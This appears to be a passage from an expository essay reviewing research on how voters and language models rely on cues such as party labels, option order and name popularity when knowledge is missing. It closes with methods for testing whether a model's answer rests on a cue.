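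Democratic share for judge = α + β × Democratic share at the top of the ballot

β is close to 1 when everyone votes for the same party in every race. It was nearly 1 in North Carolina's judicial races with labels, and across both states adding labels raised it by about 0.5. Suppose the Democratic presidential candidate does 20 points better in one district than in another. The Democratic judicial candidate also does almost 20 points better there with labels, but only about 10 points better without them. Reece and Thompson estimate that the effect of labels is about as large as the whole increase in party-line voting since the early 1970s.

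North Carolina's 2016 ballot again showed party labels for Court of Appeals candidates, but not for candidates in the Supreme Court race that Michael Morgan won. Voting for the Court of Appeals followed the presidential vote as closely as voting for other statewide offices did, while voting in the Supreme Court race followed it much less closely.

Party labels also lead more people to vote in judicial races. About 20% of those who vote for the top office vote for judges only if the ballot shows the judges' parties. Those who vote for judges without labels seem to rely partly on weaker substitutes for party. Miller and Krosnick found that ballot order matters more when labels are absent. The political scientists Brian Schaffner, Matthew Streb and Gerald Wright were among those who had earlier described the label as a powerful cue that takes voters little effort to use.

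The missing information was easy to find because every newspaper article about Ohio's judicial races since 2010 had mentioned the candidates' parties. Adding labels could also have changed who ran, but Reece and Thompson found no sign of a dramatic change in candidates' qualifications. However, only three of the 19 offices in their data changed format, and the data included just one Ohio election with labels.

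Party explains votes for more obscure offices too, as long as the ballot lists the candidates' parties. *How Partisan Are U.S. Local Elections?* (Conevska, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) found that national party loyalty accounts for voting in races with labels, based on the ballots of more than 50 million voters in over 5,700 contests. *Nationalization in Local Elections* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Naftel and colleagues, 2026) found that a voter's own party matters less in local races without labels, but the choice is still linked to the voter's views on national policy. These voters may be inferring a candidate's politics from other cues, such as the occupations that Californians used to guess a candidate's party.

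A party label could be informative even in a school board election. In exit polls of 839 voters in Michigan and Rhode Island, party loyalty strongly predicted what voters wanted from schools (*The Influence of Partisanship in Local School Board Elections*, 2025). If candidates share their party's voters' views on schools, their labels indicate something about their plans.

### Senators who vote against their party

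Dancey and Sheagley's *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (2013) used a 2006 survey that asked Americans how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills. People interested in politics were the most likely to know a senator's position when the senator had voted with the party, but also the most likely to get the position wrong when the senator had voted against the party.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a party cue takes some knowledge to use. A voter has to know which party the senator belongs to and where that party stands on the bill. The following invented figures show how both results can come from the same people:

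| | Interested voters | Uninterested voters |
|---|---|---|
| Remember how the senator voted | 20% | 5% |
| Infer it from the party | 60% | 25% |
| Don't know | 20% | 70% |
| Right about a loyal senator | 80% | 30% |
| Right about a dissenting senator | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong about a dissenting senator | 60% | 25% |

A survey can't distinguish voters who remember a loyal senator's vote from those who infer it from the party label, because both give the same answer. If the senator broke with the party, only voters who remember the vote answer correctly. In this example, interested voters know more about both senators, but they are also more often misinformed about the dissenter, because uninterested voters mostly don't answer.

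Voters could make fewer mistakes by relying less on the party label when a senator often dissents. *Heuristics in Context* predicts that they will, because it argues that people use such shortcuts mainly where they are likely to work. But a voter would need to know that the senator often dissents, which is itself knowledge of the individual.

People can also underestimate party loyalty. *Partisanship and Perceptions of Party-Line Voting in Congress* (Dancey and Sheagley, 2018) reports a 2014 survey in which people underestimated how often legislators from their own party voted the party line, even after reading that such voting was common. They were fairly accurate about the other party. Voters may therefore rely on the party label more when judging the other party's politicians than when judging their own.

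A dissenting senator could also expose a language model's reliance on the label, much as Daniel Ceccaldi's Italian-sounding name exposed BERT's reliance on names.

### How models exaggerate party differences

A model that relies on a party label also needs an accurate idea of what the party's members think. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models' ideas of Republicans and Democrats are stereotypes in a sense that psychologists have defined. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

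R = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population. Because red hair is more than five times as common among them, someone who judges by representativeness will overestimate how many have it. The resulting stereotype exaggerates a real difference.

The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, ask people to place themselves on scales such as one from 1 (government health insurance) to 7 (private insurance). They also ask where the two parties stand. Jeoung and colleagues put the questions about the parties to six models, using ten topics on which higher numbers meant more Republican views. They described the results with a formula that can be written as

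model's Republican position = R̄ + γ × (R̄ − D̄)

where R̄ and D̄ are the average positions that Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves. If γ is 0, the model matches the average Republican. If γ is positive, the model moves the party further from the Democrats than its supporters are. With averages of 5 and 4 and a γ of 0.5, for example, the model would place the Republican Party at 5.5.

The average γ was 0.44 for people and higher for every model. Llama 3 8B had the lowest at 0.59, GPT-4 had 0.89, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro had 1.66. The models generally placed Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left, and did so more than the people in the survey did.

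These averages are rough. If Republicans averaged 5 on some issue and Democrats 3, a γ of 1.66 would put the Republican Party at 8.3, above the scale's maximum of 7. The high values probably come mainly from issues where the two groups are close together, because a small error there produces a large γ.

Another problem with the comparison is that the survey participants placed themselves, while the models placed the party. A party's leaders and programme may be further from the centre than its average supporter, so a model that places the party further out than its supporters place themselves could be right. The comparison with people who also placed the parties avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the models or the people were more accurate.

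On a questionnaire about moral values that 919 people had answered, the models exaggerated less consistently. Most overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority but were close to correct on how much they care about preventing harm. Llama 3 8B often understated Republicans' concern with loyalty and authority.

Jeoung and colleagues also argue that the exaggeration comes from representativeness. To test this, they divide the exaggeration by a measure of how distinctive the group's two most representative answers are. That measure is positive whenever the groups differ, so the result is positive whenever a model exaggerates, whatever the cause. A better test would be whether models exaggerate more on issues where those answers are more distinctive.

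A model that applied these images to an unfamiliar Republican would tend to place that politician too far to the right. The questions were about whole parties, though, so we need other experiments to see how models use a label to judge individuals.

### Simulated votes in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament belong to national parties, most of which sit together in larger European groups. The Parliament publishes many of its members' individual votes, so researchers can check a model's predictions of how members voted, including those who broke with their group.

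In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) asked four open models to vote as each of 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompt described the member and included speeches from the debate with names and parties removed. The researchers varied the description given to Llama 3.1 8B to find out which details mattered. They scored its predictions with weighted F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of each kind of vote that the model correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that kind that are right.

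| Information about the member | Score |
|---|---|
| None, always predicting "for" | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name, both affiliations, age, gender, country and birthplace | 0.728 |

A politician's name alone hardly helped the model. With only the name, it mentioned the right European group at least once in its written reasoning for just 150 of 653 members. Adding the national party accounted for 87% of the improvement between giving the name alone and giving the full description. Party was therefore most of the information the model could use about these politicians.

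The largest Llama model did best, with a score of 0.793. It correctly predicted the majority position of a European group in 86% of cases. For the centre-left and liberal groups, it was nearly always right about the majority, so most of its mistakes there were about members who had voted against their group. Dancey and Sheagley found the same weakness in interested voters.

The simulated members sometimes voted against their parties, which were only slightly more united than the real ones. But roughly matching the overall amount of dissent is easier than identifying which members dissented. The models also gave a different vote in about 13% of cases when given the same prompt again, so some of the simulated dissent may have been guesswork.

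In another test, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite. The large Llama model's score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The centrist politicians it simulated mostly kept their votes, while those at either end of the spectrum switched to "against" much more often. For the centrists, party may have outweighed the arguments. However, the model also voted for 43 of the 47 proposals when it had no politician to imitate, so it already tended to vote as centrists usually do. With the reversed speeches, that number fell to 32, which suggests that the description of the politician helped keep the centrists' votes unchanged.

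### Swapping a politician's gender and adding a party

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models better evidence about each member. The models read the member's own speech and predicted whether he or she had voted for or against. In some runs, the prompt also gave the member's gender, which the researchers left as it was, swapped, or set to the same value for everyone. The test had equal numbers of votes for and against, so random guessing would be right half the time. These are the models' accuracies in per cent:

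| Model | Real gender | Swapped | All male | All female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral Large | 77.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.5 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 63.3 |

The gender label made no difference to GPT-4o, but Mistral Large was seven points less accurate when every member was labelled a woman than when every member was labelled a man. The extra errors were mainly on votes against a proposal.

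Comparing the four columns also helps show whether the smaller effects are noise. The real and swapped labels together pair every speech once with "male" and once with "female", and so do the last two columns. The two pairs of columns should therefore have the same average, apart from random variation. Claude's averages are 82.1% and 79.9%, a gap almost as large as its three-point difference between men and women, so its apparent gender effect could be noise. Mistral's averages differ by only one point, so its effect is more likely to be real.

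Telling the models which European group the member belonged to had a modest effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by one to three percentage points for most groups and fell by a fraction of a point for the two largest. The biggest gain was Gemini's, from 76% to 87% for the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, but Llama became slightly less accurate for the same group.

When the researchers removed the speech and left only the topic and the member's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.4%, and it answered "for" almost every time. The paper concludes that models don't simply rely on gender or group. That conclusion is reasonable for gender, but the prompts in this run didn't mention the group, so the results can't show how a model would answer given a party label and no speech.

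Party could have been a better guide than the speech. According to the same paper, someone who knew how most of a member's group voted on a proposal and assumed the member voted the same way would have been right 88% of the time. None of the models was that accurate overall.

Both studies fit the idea that party matters most when a model has no better information. In the first, the models did not see each member's own words, and party was almost the only useful detail. In the second, the speech already contained most of what the label could have added. The comparison is loose, however, because the studies used different models, votes and measures.

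### When the evidence about a party is missing or unclear

Chatbots often answer political questions by finding documents and summarising them. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when those documents don't settle the question. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections stood on particular issues. The prompt normally included a passage based on the party's own explanation of its position. In other versions, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague, added a conflicting one, or replaced it with the position of a politically distant party.

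When the German test included no passage, GPT-5.4 always abstained. Claude and Qwen almost always pointed out that the evidence was missing but still answered some questions from memory. These answers matched the party's actual position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

The models may have recalled those positions or inferred them from general knowledge of the party. A model could guess that Die Linke, a left-wing German party, favours more social spending without remembering the party's position. To tell recall from inference, a tester would have to look at positions that are unusual for the party, as Dancey and Sheagley looked at senators' unusual votes.

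When the passage gave an opposing party's position, the models scored within a point of their results with the correct passage. They mostly reported the position in the passage, even though it contradicted what the party stands for, so a clear record in the prompt can override the party label.

The models had more trouble with conflicting passages. In the German test, GPT and Qwen often followed the first passage, which usually matched the party's real position. They may have favored it because it matched what they had learned in training, or because it came first. The Dutch test didn't show this preference.

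Peters and colleagues replaced the party's name with a neutral label such as "Party A" to isolate the name's effect. The models then handled vague evidence slightly better for most parties, as one would expect if they had been using the real name to fill the gaps. But GPT and Qwen did clearly worse for BSW, a German party founded in 2024. The researchers suggest that models may have too little knowledge of new parties to recognize inconclusive evidence about them. This explanation is tentative because the BSW results cover only 17 of the 38 issues, and the study infers the models' prior knowledge from their answers instead of measuring it.

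Names also affected tone. Models tended to soften the parties' language, and they softened the far-right AfD's the most. The AfD's results also improved the most when its name was hidden. Three smaller language models did all the grading, and no human checked it. They disagreed most about this kind of softening.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some voters now use chatbots to help with long ballots, where they would otherwise rely on cues. *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a 2026 New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how Mia Taylor of Los Angeles County photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. When Taylor, a liberal Democrat, asked for progressive groups and strategic options, Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and recommended a candidate for mayor. A group's endorsement can partly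 substitute for a missing party label.

A party label doesn't help much in a primary where many candidates belong to the same party. Another Californian, Robert Siebelink, faced 61 candidates for governor and asked Claude which ones best matched his values. His final choice was between two Democrats, so only information about the individuals could distinguish them.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested this kind of advice on a large scale, though for parties and not for individual candidates. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025 on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how important each issue was to them. Gemini recommended a party for each person. The researchers then calculated how well each party fitted the voter, using experts' ratings of where the parties stand:

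fit = −Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

A perfect match scores 0. One point of disagreement on an issue of the highest importance, which counts as 5, lowers the score by 5.

Gemini chose the best-fitting party for almost 70% of the voters. If they had followed its advice, just over half would have voted for a party closer to their own views on these issues, and about 12% for one further away. The average improvement was 43% larger for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested. A chatbot's stored knowledge of the parties could replace some of the knowledge that the least interested voters lacked.

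But Gemini's errors favoured the AfD, which it recommended to 29% of the voters, compared with about 19% under the fit formula. It recommended Die Linke to 2% rather than the formula's 5%, and hardly ever recommended BSW.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data than the smaller left-wing parties. This could explain why Gemini mostly recommended the much larger SPD to people who fitted Die Linke. It explains the AfD's extra recommendations less well, because those went mainly to people who fitted the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and the CDU/CSU is a well-known party that has led most of Germany's postwar governments.

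They also consider that Gemini may see the parties' positions differently from the experts, or may not choose by distance. For example, it could have matched people who want less immigration with the party best known for that view, even if a more moderate party was closer to them. That would resemble the representativeness in the study by Jeoung and colleagues, but the German data don't test it.

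Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Some campaign strategists seem to agree, since they have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. The concern is plausible, but it is Velez's judgement rather than a measured result. The German study didn't measure how much coverage the parties received, so it can't confirm the concern either.

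A direct test would use obscure candidates, real or invented, with equally detailed positions but different amounts of coverage. It could also vary their party, their names and their order on the ballot. Neither study of party advice did this. The Parliament studies varied party and gender, but the politicians were sitting members with public records.

Voters can partly get around the problem by supplying the evidence themselves. Before a school board election, David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies political persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. This gives little-known candidates who took part a better chance of being considered, even without local press coverage.

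## Do models use cues only when knowledge runs out?

Language models also follow surface cues when they know enough to answer without them. In one study, small models relied on cues almost regardless of how good their knowledge was, while larger models relied on them more when their knowledge was poor.

### Asking for the answer and for the facts behind it

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. As a knowledge check, they separately asked for the length of each river, to test whether the model knew the facts it would need for the comparison.

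The study covered ten topics, including the populations of cities, the heights of mountains and the heat of chili peppers. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and in six wordings, three of which asked for the smaller of the two. When asking for the numbers, they used three wordings and kept the answer the model was most confident in.

All the models would have done better if they had compared their own numbers instead of answering directly. The smallest ones barely beat chance on direct comparisons, even though their numbers put the pairs in the right order much more often. Larger models did better on the comparisons, but not always because they had better numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but still made more mistakes when comparing.

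The models' numerical answers may look somewhat more accurate than they were, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' software picked the one closest to the truth. A model can't choose this way when it compares two rivers.

### Separating the cues from the knowledge

Lehmann and colleagues looked at three cues: the order of the two names, their popularity (measured by page views), and word association. A name is strongly associated with size if it tends to appear in the same kinds of contexts as words like "longest" or "largest".

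These cues can be informative. Popularity's cue validity, meaning how often the more popular of two items has the larger value, was 68% for the populations of countries, 63% for cities, and 50% for the heights of buildings, which is chance. It was only 24% for the atomic numbers of chemical elements, because familiar elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen have low atomic numbers. A model that correctly picks Mount Everest over an obscure mountain may therefore be using knowledge of the heights or just picking the more famous name.

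To tell these apart, the researchers built a balanced subset of the comparisons. They labelled each comparison by whether the larger entity was the more popular, whether it came first, whether its name was closer to words for "large", and whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order. They then kept the same number of comparisons for each of the 16 combinations of these features. In this subset, choosing the more popular entity gives the right answer half the time, whether or not the model's numbers order the pair correctly.

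This discards most of the data, leaving 4,800 of 22,872 city comparisons and 90 of 4,704 country comparisons for Qwen3 32B. Ninety comparisons can't be divided equally among 16 combinations, so the smallest subsets can't have been fully balanced. The model's numbers are also wrong in half of the subset, far more often than usual. The subset can therefore show how strongly each feature affects a model's choices, but not how often cues decide ordinary questions.

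### How strongly each cue affects the answer

Lehmann and colleagues measured each effect with a risk ratio:

RR = P(correct | the feature favours the right answer) / P(correct | it favours the wrong answer)

If a model is right 60% of the time when the longer river comes first and 30% when it comes second, the ratio for order is 2. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Some models prefer the first name and others the second, so for order the researchers always divided the higher figure by the lower one.

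| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | up to about 1.5, in the largest models |

Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model. In most small and medium-sized models, it also mattered more than the model's own numbers. Popularity and word association had smaller effects in models of all sizes.

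Risk ratios are a poor way to compare models, because the same gain in accuracy gives a smaller ratio when the starting accuracy is higher. An increase from 30% to 40% gives a ratio of 1.33, but an increase from 60% to 70% gives only 1.17. Lehmann and colleagues warn about this in an appendix, but in the main text they still treat the higher ratios for numbers in large models as a sign that these models rely more on knowledge. Their other analyses support that conclusion better.

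### Predicting a model's choice from cues alone

In one of these analyses, the researchers tried to predict each model's choices without using anything it knew about the numbers. Their predictor can be written as

log-odds of choosing the first name = a + b × popularity + c × association

where popularity and association are 1 if they favour the first name and −1 if they favour the second. The constant a represents the model's preference for a position. With a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, for example, the predicted chance of choosing the first name is 67% when both cues favour it and still 52% when both favour the other name.

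On average, the cue-based predictor correctly predicted about 59% of Llama 3 1B's choices, 70% of OLMo 2 7B's and 65% of Qwen3 32B's. It was more accurate than a prediction based on the model's own numbers for the smallest models. For larger models, the numbers were more accurate, though the cues remained competitive. The comparison slightly favours the cues, because the researchers fitted the predictor to each model's choices but did not adjust the numbers in the same way.

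They then sorted the choices into four cases:

| | Matches the cue prediction | Doesn't match the cue prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the model's numbers** | Could come from either | Suggests knowledge |
| **Doesn't match the model's numbers** | Suggests cues | Unexplained |

When cues and numbers disagreed, small models such as Llama 3 1B more often followed the cues, and large models more often followed the numbers. Choices that matched only the numbers were usually right, and choices that matched only the cues were often wrong.

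Few choices matched neither prediction, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that numbers and cues explain most of what the models do. This is weak evidence because there are only two options, so any choice matches one of the predictions when they differ. If the predictions agreed half the time, a model choosing at random would match neither prediction in only 25% of its choices.

When a choice matched both predictions, the researchers swapped the two names and asked again. In almost all models, about 30% of these choices stayed the same even though the cue prediction had changed, which suggests that the models were using their numbers. Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 7B often switched to the other entity, matching the new cue prediction, so their original choices were probably based on the order of the names.

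### When large models rely on cues

The central finding is that, in the larger models, the numbers tended to be less reliable when a choice matched only the cues than when it matched only the numbers. In the cue-only cases, the numbers were further from the truth, varied more with the wording of the question, and were closer together, so a small error could reverse their order.

Lehmann and colleagues measured these differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. For the gap between a model's two numbers, d was about 0.04 in models with 1 billion parameters and 0.79 in those with 32 billion. If the gaps follow a bell curve and we randomly pair a choice that followed the numbers with one that followed the cues, the first has the wider gap 51% of the time when d is 0.04 and 71% of the time when d is 0.79.

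The large model uses its numbers where they are most reliable, while the small one often follows a cue even when its numbers would have given the right answer. This difference can explain how a large model can beat a small one that has equally good numbers.

The researchers describe the larger models as choosing between two strategies, but a model could produce the same pattern without switching. As with position effects on unfamiliar questions, a cue could have the same influence on every comparison but determine the answer only when the difference between the model's numbers is too small to outweigh it. Models of different sizes might then differ only in how much weight they give to their numbers. The analysis is descriptive, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

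### What reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues also let three Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answered. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and so did agreement with the models' own numbers. In the two larger models, the effects of all three cues became negligible. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effect of order shrank but was still decisive, and the effects of the other two cues stayed about the same.

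Even with reasoning, the models' choices often disagreed with the numbers they gave. Some models seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to justify it, so their written reasoning does not reliably show how they reached it. Others skipped the reasoning or ran out of space.

Some of the inconsistent answers were better than the numbers they contradicted. When asked directly, Qwen3 32B put Mount Davis in the United States at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier in France at 1,686. When it reasoned about which was lower, it arrived at 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. The real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. The study counts this answer as inconsistent because it contradicts the numbers from the direct question. All three examples of reasoning printed in the paper follow this pattern, so models may have given at least some of the wrong numbers because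 they failed to retrieve better ones.

### Missing knowledge and failed retrieval

A model may answer from a cue because it never stored the relevant fact, or because it stored the fact but did not retrieve it when answering. The answers can look identical in both cases. Reasoning or a hint may help a model retrieve a stored fact, but a missing fact has to come from further training or from the prompt.

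*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vocabulary. Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had to name the words described by 1,503 English definitions and 903 Chinese ones. A model failed on a definition only if none of 21 attempts produced an acceptable word. The models failed on 15–29% of the English definitions and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder.

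The models then had to pick each word from four options, shown in four different orders. They passed if they picked the right word in at least three of the orders, so always choosing A wasn't enough. Among the earlier failures with a clear result on this test, the models recognised about 92% of the English words and 83% of the Chinese ones.

A model that recognises the right word may not have known which word the definition described, because it could have worked out which option fitted best. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that partly fitted the definition, the models chose the replacement in 28–41% of cases. When the wrong options were harder to rule out and the model also had to define the word correctly, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by only 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. Under the strictest count, unrecognised words outnumbered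 recognised ones in Chinese.

A better test was to give the models the first letter of the missing word, or the first character in Chinese. In 20 new attempts without a hint, the models produced 11% of the English words they had failed on. They produced 62% when given the correct first letter and 5% when given a wrong one. In Chinese, the correct first character raised the share from 4.5% to 34%.

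In one case, Qwen2.5 72B had to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. When told that the word began with u, it answered "unilateralism" all 20 times. Its first answer never varied, so it didn't look like a guess. Someone who only repeated the question would have concluded that the model didn't know the word.

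The letter may have helped the model search its vocabulary for a word that fitted, rather than retrieve one it already linked to the definition. The test also hardly works outside vocabulary, as the hint recovered only 2% of the answers on 300 questions about other kinds of facts.

Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence for facts about people and places. They compared what models had stored with what they could recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failure to recall stored facts caused a growing share of the errors, and more than 70% of them for GPT-5.2. So a small model that gives a cue-based answer has probably never stored the fact, while a large model may well have stored it, at least if the fact is in Wikipedia.

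A list of options can help models retrieve facts they have stored. Without options, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), but only 74% when the question reversed it (which band played its first gig at that club?). When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder. A model that fails an open question may therefore still know the answer and be able to pick it from a list.

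Extra computation can help a model answer factual questions even when it adds no information. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 21% without reasoning to 26%, and on another from 46% to 55%. Using the sentence only once helped less. Real reasoning helped more, partly because the model recalled related facts that led to the answer. But when those facts were false, the answer was more likely to be wrong.

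### Mistakes newer models make despite knowing the facts

Several studies test parts of this on newer models, though none repeats the comparison of cues and numbers or includes the leading models of late 2026. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. A simple version would ask which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The mention of relativity suggests Einstein, even though the description rules him out.

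Two separate questions checked whether the model knew how the decisive fact applied to each scientist. The table shows the error rates, in per cent, for questions where the model passed both checks and for those where it failed at least one. Random choice would give an error rate of 50%.

| Model | Passed both, little or no reasoning | Passed both, more reasoning | Did not pass both, little or no reasoning | Did not pass both, more reasoning |
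|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 2.6 | 19.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 39.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 6.0 | 41.3 | 27.9 |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek did only slightly better on questions where it knew both facts than on others, much like the small models that made little use of their numbers. With reasoning, it used what it knew far more often. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions.

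When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to between 0% and 3.4%, so the models could handle the format. Abdallah and colleagues had no such control when they tested models on questions the models had already answered without options. The knowledge checks could be stricter, however, because a model may pass both by luck. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* describes earlier work that counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly over repeated attempts.

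Fame doesn't explain the errors. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 8.2% of cases when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and in 13.5% otherwise. It had probably learned more about famous scientists, which made them easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues suspect that associations with particular institutions, awards or fields mislead the models, but they couldn't measure these associations in the training data.

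They also wrote 500 everyday questions that contained all the necessary information. In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. But the wrong option was always the one the cue suggested, so even random errors would look like reliance on the cue. The models clearly failed to use information in the questions, but the test can't show that the cue caused this.

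### Order effects when the answer is uncertain

Other studies suggest that the order of the options matters most when a model has little reason to prefer one of them. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2026 study by Tamba of four commercial models, which could detect a position effect only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the effect mainly where a model valued two options almost equally.

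*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no position effect on questions from the American law school entrance test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 98% or more of 1,037 questions right in either order of the answer options. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers when the order changed, but just as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The study concludes that these changes were random, but a model with a consistent bias toward the first option could produce the same result, because shuffling moves the right answer into first place about as often as out of it.

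*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a better method, putting the right answer in the same position throughout each run. When GPT-5.2 worked step by step on English exam questions, its accuracy differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between positions. On a sample of the same questions in Chinese, the difference was 20.8 points. The model may have had more trouble retrieving its knowledge in Chinese, but the study didn't test that knowledge separately and can't rule out other causes, such as trouble with the answer format. For the newer DeepSeek V4, the differences were only 1.5 points in English and 2.2 in Chinese.

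The order of the options can also affect a model's choice when there is no fact to retrieve. In one set of two-option policy scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), GPT chose the second option 62% of the time and Claude 55%, while Gemini favored neither position. In another set, all three models chose each position about half the time.

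## How can a tester show that an answer rests on a cue?

A tester who can only ask questions and read the answers has to show that the model lacks the relevant fact and that its answer changes when only the cue changes. A full procedure starts with a knowledge check, continues with invented subjects, swap tests and rewordings, and ends with a design that varies several cues at once.

### Checking what the model knows

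The knowledge check should be an open question, because a model can often pick the right option from a list by ruling out the others. The check also needs many attempts. Even with 21 attempts, the number Xia and colleagues used, a model that recalls a fact in one attempt out of ten has about an 11% chance of failing every time (0.9²¹).

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, gave 36 models names with short descriptions, such as a job and a field, and asked what the models knew about each one. A separate model gave credit only for a correct, specific fact that nobody could guess or work out from the description. Answers about invented people passed at most 2% of the time. Answers about invented papers passed 6% of the time, because a title gives some idea of the contents.

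A pass shows that the model has some information about the person, but it may still lack the fact in question. A model that can describe a researcher's best-known work may lack her birthplace, so the tester has to ask for the birthplace as well. Asking the model whether it knows her is a poor substitute, because Li and Shi found that such self-reports reflect how well known a person is likely to be, not what information the model has.

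### Asking about invented subjects

No model can recall a fact about something that doesn't exist, so any specific answer must come from somewhere else. But it is hard to make sure that the subject really is invented. Jung and Gonen combined parts of real terms and titles into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search still flagged 4.6% of a sample as existing. People are harder to invent, because almost any plausible name belongs to somebody. A tester can add an invented office and town so that no real person fits the description.

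A model may decline to answer a question just because a name in it sounds invented. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore separates obviously invented names from plausible ones. It asks for the capital of the invented "Karvistan" and also of Vanuatu, a real country whose name might sound made up. A model that declines both questions is probably reacting to the sound of the name.

The wording of a question also affects how often a model abstains. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether an invented term existed, it failed to abstain in 6% of cases. When they asked what the term meant, which assumes that it exists, the model failed to abstain in 42%. The tester should therefore use the same wording for questions about invented and real subjects.

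How models respond to invented subjects is some evidence of how they respond to rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented terms and names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real ones, but only at 0.31 with those for common ones. This comparison covers how often models abstain, not which cues they follow when they answer.

### A worked swap test

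The figures in this example are invented. A model has to choose between two invented candidates, A and B, and the tester asks 100 times with A named first and 100 times with B named first.

| | Model chooses A | Model chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 80 | 20 |
| B listed first | 40 | 60 |

The model chose the first name in 80 + 60 = 140 of 200 cases (70%) and chose A in 80 + 40 = 120 (60%). Moving A from second place to first raised A's share from 40% to 80%, a position effect of 40 percentage points. Because each candidate came first equally often, position can't explain why the model chose A more than half the time overall. Something about A's name also made the model more likely to choose A.

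The 95% uncertainty range for the position effect is

0.80 − 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.12

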